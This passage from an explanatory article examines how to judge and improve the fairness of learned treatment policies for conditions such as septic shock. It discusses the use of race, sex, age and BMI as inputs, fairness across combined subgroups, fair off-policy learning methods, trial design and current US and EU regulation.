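The case for using race is weaker than the case for using sex, because race is usually a crude stand-in for something else. In the COAG example, a tool that tested for the missing variants would set the right dose for anyone who carries them, whatever their race. Broad racial labels also hide differences between the communities they combine. Until 2021, widely used US formulas estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same blood test result, age and sex, which could delay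 referral for a transplant. Two kidney societies then recommended a formula without race. A lower estimate can also lead doctors to reduce the dose of some drugs, so the new formula isn't better for every purpose.

A reasonable rule is to use a sensitive characteristic as an input only if evidence from outside the training records supports a difference in treatment and no directly measurable factor would guide treatment better. To check for unequal gains, an analyst needs to know patients' sex and race whether or not the policy uses them.

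### Age, weight and chronic illness

Age differs from sex and race because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A rule that favours younger patients could therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, if it stays in force that long. But people who are already old when a hospital introduces the rule never get the advantage it gives to younger patients.

The priority view gives no clear answer about age. Parfit distinguishes being worse off at a particular time from being worse off in one's life as a whole. An 85-year-old in septic shock may have a lower chance of survival than a 30-year-old, but a 30-year-old who dies has had 55 fewer years of life. The choice of reward can settle which group takes priority without anyone noticing. Suppose a policy raises survival by 4 percentage points at age 85, where survivors live 5 more years on average, and by 2 points at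 age 30, where they live 50 more. The older patients gain twice as much in survival, but they gain only 0.2 years of life each on average, compared with 1 year for the younger patients.

Arguments about BMI often concern whether people are responsible for their weight. Temkin objects only to inequalities that are undeserved and not voluntary, so calling a smaller gain for people with obesity less unfair would require evidence that they chose their weight. A BMI measurement doesn't provide that evidence, because weight also depends on genes, medicines and income. Responsibility for weight would also be a strange reason to accept worse treatment for septic shock. If a policy often recommends less treatment for heavier patients and nobody explains why, it may also add to stigma, because patients and staff may take it as a judgement about who deserves care. Any clinical reason for the difference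 should be stated openly and corrected where possible. For example, if a fixed dose is too low for a heavy patient, the dose should be changed.

Fairness research can also overlook people with obesity or several chronic diseases, because most of it starts from groups that the law protects. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health care AI and warn that this focus can miss other patients at risk. The standards conflict sharply for patients with chronic illness. These patients often have the lowest survival and so the strongest claim to priority, but their other diseases may limit how much any policy can help them.

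### Fairness in combined groups

A policy can meet every one of these standards for men and women, and for old and young, while harming half of all patients. In this example, each combination of age and sex contains a quarter of the patients:

| Gain in points | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | −2 | +8 | +3 |
| 65 and over | +8 | −2 | +3 |
| All ages | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. In their example, a model gives a positive decision to every Black man and every White woman, but to no Black women or White men. Each sex and each race therefore receives positive decisions half of the time. They found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness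 of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), models that researchers had adjusted to be fair by one characteristic at a time often remained substantially unfair to groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

We cannot demand fairness for every conceivable group, however. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. For a treatment policy, the equivalent group would be patients who died under the policy but would have survived without it. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness only for groups that can be described simply using chosen characteristics.

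Even then there can be many groups, since 18 yes-or-no characteristics produce 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is as hard as the machine learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts noisy labels better than chance. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice. For a learned policy, noise is probably a greater obstacle than computation, because an analyst can see each patient's recorded treatment but not how much that patient would gain.

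Their definition multiplies the size of a disparity by the group's share of the population, so a 20-point disparity in 2% of patients counts for 0.4, less than a 1-point disparity in half of them, which counts for 0.5. This keeps chance findings in tiny groups from dominating the audit, but a policy can pass even if it seriously harms a few people.

Clinicians who review a policy's recommendations are unlikely to catch harms that the audit misses. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that oversight by a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harm to groups defined by a combination of traits. For example, if a policy lowered survival among underweight women over 80 by 4 percentage points, a doctor who treats ten such patients a year would expect one extra death every two and a half years.

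## What can be done if a policy helps some groups more than others?

The smallest change a hospital can make is to limit the policy to certain patients. It can also retrain the policy to serve the worse-off group better, or collect more evidence about that group.

### Limiting use

The hospital can leave decisions to its clinicians in any group where the policy hasn't shown a gain. Under a strict rule, it uses the policy only in groups whose estimated gain is significantly above zero, while a more lenient rule allows the policy in every group except those with a significant loss.

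Suppose the estimated gain has a standard error of 1 percentage point in a large group and 4 points in a small one, and both rules use a one-sided test at the 5% level. The chance that the policy ends up treating each group is:

| Group and true effect | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large group, gains 3 points | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| Small group, gains 3 points | 19% | 99% |
| Large group, loses 4 points | Nearly 0% | 1% |
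| Small group, loses 4 points | Under 1% | 74% |

Both rules usually make the right decision for the large group. For the small group, the strict rule withholds a helpful policy about four times in five, and the lenient rule allows a harmful one about three times in four.

The better rule for the small group depends on how likely harm seemed before the study. If the group has a 90% chance of gaining 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 4, it gains 2.4 points on average under the lenient rule and 0.5 under the strict one. The strict rule becomes better once the chance of harm exceeds about 45%, or at a lower chance if the hospital considers a death that the policy causes worse than one it fails to prevent. Giving clinicians the recommendation as optional advice doesn't avoid the choice between the rules, because they have no better evidence than the hospital on whether to follow it.

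Requiring overlap, as the MOSIC search by Chen and colleagues does, can also exclude a group. For example, requiring that patients have at least a 10% chance of receiving each treatment would exclude a group in which clinicians gave the drug to 4% of patients. Excluding the group is sensible if the drug endangers these patients, but if clinicians have withheld it for no medical reason, the group remains undertreated.

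A policy limited to certain groups also needs a new evaluation in patients whose data were not used to choose those groups. Suppose the true gain is zero in ten groups and each estimate has a standard error of 3 points. If the hospital keeps only the groups with positive estimates, their average estimated gain will be about 2.4 points.

### Retraining for a fairer result

Limiting use can prevent harm, but it can't improve what the policy offers a group. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a way to choose a new policy in two steps. They first discard any policy if another one would be better for one group and no worse for the other. Economists call the remaining policies Pareto optimal. Each of them maximises

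α × W₁ + (1 − α) × W₀

for some weight α between 0 and 1, where W₁ and W₀ are the average benefits in the two groups compared with treating nobody. From these policies they choose the least unfair, using whatever measure of unfairness the decision-maker prefers. An ordinary learning algorithm sets α to the first group's share of patients, whereas here the choice of fairness measure determines it.

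Of the three hospital policies compared earlier, the method discards policy 3 because policy 2 is better for the smaller group and equally good for the larger one. If unfairness is measured as the gap in survival between the groups, the method then picks policy 2 over policy 1.

The method assumes a single decision to treat or not, overlap, no unmeasured confounding and a fairly simple form of policy, such as a linear rule. Viviano and Bradic tested it on 335 students who applied for an entrepreneurship programme, of whom 26% were women. At most 150 could get a place, and the outcome was whether they later worked in their start-up:

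| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total benefit, sex allowed as an input | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Largest total benefit, sex not allowed | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Sex not allowed, and women must benefit at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Fair policy targeting, smallest difference in the share treated | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The policy in the third row satisfies a fairness constraint but is worse for both sexes than the one in the first row. Fair policy targeting avoids that outcome, but it helps women while making men worse off, and the average over all students falls from about 30% to 27%. With only about 87 women in the data, chance may explain part of these differences.

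A Pareto-optimal policy can still harm a group, although Viviano and Bradic justify their approach with the medical principle "first do no harm". This is because the method compares policies with each other, not with clinicians' current care. A policy with survival of 88% in the larger group and 58% in the smaller one would pass the first step because it is better for the larger group than any of the three, even though survival in the smaller group is 60% under current care. A hospital should therefore also require that no group do worse than under current care.

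Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, instead build fairness into the training objective. One version maximises the overall policy value minus λ times the gap between the two groups' values, like the mixed egalitarian score described earlier. Another maximises the smaller of those two values. The method can also keep the policy from depending on a characteristic such as sex. A neural network compresses the patient's other characteristics into a summary that predicts the outcome but contains as little information as possible about sex, and the policy uses only that summary. The method handles one yes-or-no decision and, like fair policy targeting, needs overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

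They simulated loan decisions, with these results:

| Policy | Value, worse-off group | Value, better-off group |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Characteristic hidden | About 0.01 | About 1.45 |
| Characteristic hidden, smaller value maximised | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Hiding the characteristic removed almost all of the worse-off group's value without raising the other group's. Maximising the smaller value reversed that loss but halved the better-off group's value. The paper concludes that this objective raised the worse-off group above its level under the unrestricted policy, but the figures show no such rise. A second test, on data from an experiment that offered public health insurance to adults in Oregon, doesn't show one either. Men were the worse-off sex in that test, with a value of 0.101 without restrictions and 0.100 with the fairness objective.

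Frauen and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this. If the policy may use the characteristic and can take any form, it can already give the worst-off group the highest value that group could have. The algorithm chooses the best treatment for each group separately, as with the two doses in the earlier example. Maximising the smaller value is therefore mainly useful when the policy can't use the characteristic, or when groups compete for limited places.

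*RISE* (Tan, Seymour and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where the records contain an important characteristic that the policy can't use at the bedside, because of fairness concerns or because the result arrives too late. The method uses this characteristic in training to estimate outcomes. For each type of patient that the policy can distinguish, it then picks the treatment with the best worst-case outcome across the hidden characteristic, or the best 25th-percentile outcome if that characteristic is continuous. In the paper's toy example, one treatment gives outcomes of 30 and 0 in two hidden groups, and the other gives 11 and 13. A rule that maximises the average picks the first treatment, while RISE picks the second.

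The RISE study used data from 6,539 sepsis patients in Pittsburgh to learn who should receive vasopressors in the first 24 hours. The hidden characteristics were blood lactate and organ failure score, so the results don't measure fairness by age or sex. Among the patients most at risk from a wrong guess, an outcome model predicted 92.3% survival under RISE and 90.8% under a comparable rule that maximised average survival. For another average-based method, the model predicted higher survival than RISE across all patients (98.4% against 97.2%) but only 87.5% among those most at risk.

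RISE compares levels of outcome, not gains, so a group with poor survival under any treatment can determine the choice. If one dose gave two groups survival of 82% and 64%, and another gave them 99% and 63.9%, RISE would choose the first.

### Do the patients who would benefit get the treatment?

Two groups can gain equally on average even if one has more patients whom treatment would save but the policy doesn't treat. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove that even data from a randomised trial generally can't show how many such patients there are, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. If survival is 60% without a drug and 70% with it, the drug might save 10 patients in 100 and harm none, or save 40 and kill 30.

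If treatment never harms anyone, we can calculate the share of patients the drug would save whom the policy treats. Suppose the drug would raise survival by an average of 10 percentage points in half of the women and 2 points in the other half, and the policy treats only the first half. It then treats 10/12, or 83%, of the women whom the drug would save. If all men would gain 6 points and the policy treats half of them, it treats 50% of the men whom the drug would save.

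Kallus and Zhou also derive bounds for treatments that may harm some people. If the drug could harm up to 5% of patients of any type, the policy reaches between 59% and 88% of the women the drug could save, and between 35% and 65% of the men. The ranges overlap, so it is no longer certain which sex the policy serves better.

In a French trial of job training with about 7,950 participants, a policy based on predicted benefit seemed to miss a larger share of the people who would benefit among older participants than among those under 26, by up to 10 percentage points. It is plausible that job training rarely leaves anyone without a job they would otherwise have had, but vasopressors can certainly harm patients. Such harm isn't a problem for the subgroup gain, because it compares averages and doesn't depend on which individuals benefit.

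### Staying close to common practice

Where a group has few records, a policy can keep to clinicians' most common treatments, the approach of Matsson and colleagues described earlier. They use decision trees to group similar patients, and they tested the resulting policies in sepsis with rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
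| Clinicians' policy | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments, in clinicians' proportions | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning (four methods) | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatments | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The random policy has the highest estimated value, which shows that estimates with tiny effective sample sizes are very unreliable. The best-supported new policy, in the third row, gains 3.5 reward points, or about 1.8 percentage points of survival. In rheumatoid arthritis, the most common treatment again had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Its effective sample size was 406, compared with 3 to 7 for reinforcement learning.

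For a small group, this approach limits the risk of an untested treatment, but it can standardize unfair care. If clinicians undertreat women and the trees separate the sexes, the policy will undertreat women more consistently than the clinicians did. If the trees don't separate them, women will receive the treatment most common among similar patients of both sexes. Matsson and colleagues' main results don't include gains by subgroup, so they don't show which groups would benefit from more standard care.

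### Why a constraint may not hold in new patients

A training algorithm can enforce a fairness constraint only on estimates. Suppose a team requires that the estimated gain in a small group be at least zero, and considers 20 candidate policies. The group's true average loss is 2 points under every policy, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. On average, about six of the 20 policies will meet the requirement. The algorithm will then choose the one of these that looks best overall, and new patients in the small group will still lose an average of 2 points.

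Constraints on the gap between groups have the same weakness. If the estimated gap is zero with a standard error of 4 points, the true gap could easily be 8 points in either direction. Frauen and colleagues' error bounds also widen as the smallest group's share of patients shrinks. If that group makes up 5% of patients, the bound on the error in the worst-off group's value is at least 20 times as wide as the bound for the overall value.

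A safer procedure is to train the policy on one set of patients and test the constraint on another, using a lower confidence bound for each group's gain. In the example, a policy that harms the small group by 2 points would pass a one-sided 5% test only about 2% of the time. But a policy that helps the group by 3 points would pass only 19% of the time, the same rate as under the strict rule above. If no policy passes, the hospital can keep its clinicians' decisions for that group while it collects more data.

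### Collecting the missing evidence

Records from other hospitals help most if clinicians there sometimes gave the group the treatments the policy recommends. Before requesting outcome data, an analyst can ask how often they did.

If no hospital has given the group those treatments, a trial can create the missing overlap. In a stratified trial, researchers randomise patients separately within each group, which keeps the two arms balanced in every group. Stratification doesn't make a small group larger, so researchers may also want to recruit more of its members. If the small group makes up 10% of patients, a trial that recruits 10,000 patients in proportion has 1,000 from the small group and 9,000 from the large one. Recruiting 1,800 from each would measure the difference in gain equally well with 3,600 patients. But the researchers would have to screen about 18,000 patients to find 1,800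 from the small group, so the smaller trial could take longer.

If the gain in the large group is well established, the hospital can use the policy there and randomise only in the small group. Detecting a rise in survival from 60% to 64% with 80% power would take about 4,600 patients from that group, so many hospitals would probably need to work together.

Monitoring after launch is also slow to detect changes in mortality. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients a year from a small group, and the policy lowers their survival from 60% to 56%. Even if the hospital knew the earlier survival rate exactly, it would need about 940 patients, or nearly five years, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a single one-sided test. Repeated checks would need a stricter threshold, and so more patients. Staff can look for earlier signs of a problem in each group, such as side effects, missing measurements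 and how often clinicians reject the recommendation. These signs can prompt a chart review, though they don't measure the policy's benefit.

Comparing results with those from earlier years can also mislead, because patients and other treatments change. The hospital can avoid this by continuing to assign some patients at random to usual care, where that is ethical. This also lets researchers use later records to find out whether another treatment would have been better, which they couldn't do if every patient received the treatment the policy recommended.

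### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers should validate performance and safety across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices after launch. The FDA included a final version in its plans for fiscal 2026, but only on the B-list, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as guidance the agency will publish "as resources permit". Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the priorities for fiscal 2027. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding.

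The FDA has already finalised advice on updates to AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A developer can describe planned changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application each time. This could speed up retraining when monitoring shows that a group is doing badly.

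A separate US rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, but does not list body mass index. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding have had to make reasonable efforts to identify these tools and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

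The EU AI Act treats AI in many medical devices as high-risk. Developers of such systems must use sufficiently representative data, check for biases and, where appropriate, report performance for specific groups. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

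TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for research articles about clinical prediction models, recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups and describing any steps taken to make the model fair. It is voluntary unless a journal requires it.

| Guidance or rule | Status in late 2026 | Main concern for subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft from January 2025, final version planned | Performance and safety |
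| US Section 1557 rule | In effect since May 2025 | Discrimination by providers |
| EU AI Act | Law in force, medical device duties not yet applicable | Data quality, bias and performance |
| TRIPOD+AI | Published in 2024, voluntary | Accuracy of predictions |

None of the four specifically requires evidence that patients in each group do better under a learned policy than under their clinicians' decisions. A model could predict death equally accurately in men and women and still recommend a treatment that helps only men. The CONSORT standard for randomised trials comes closer, because it covers differences in treatment effect between subgroups, but it applies only after someone has run a trial.
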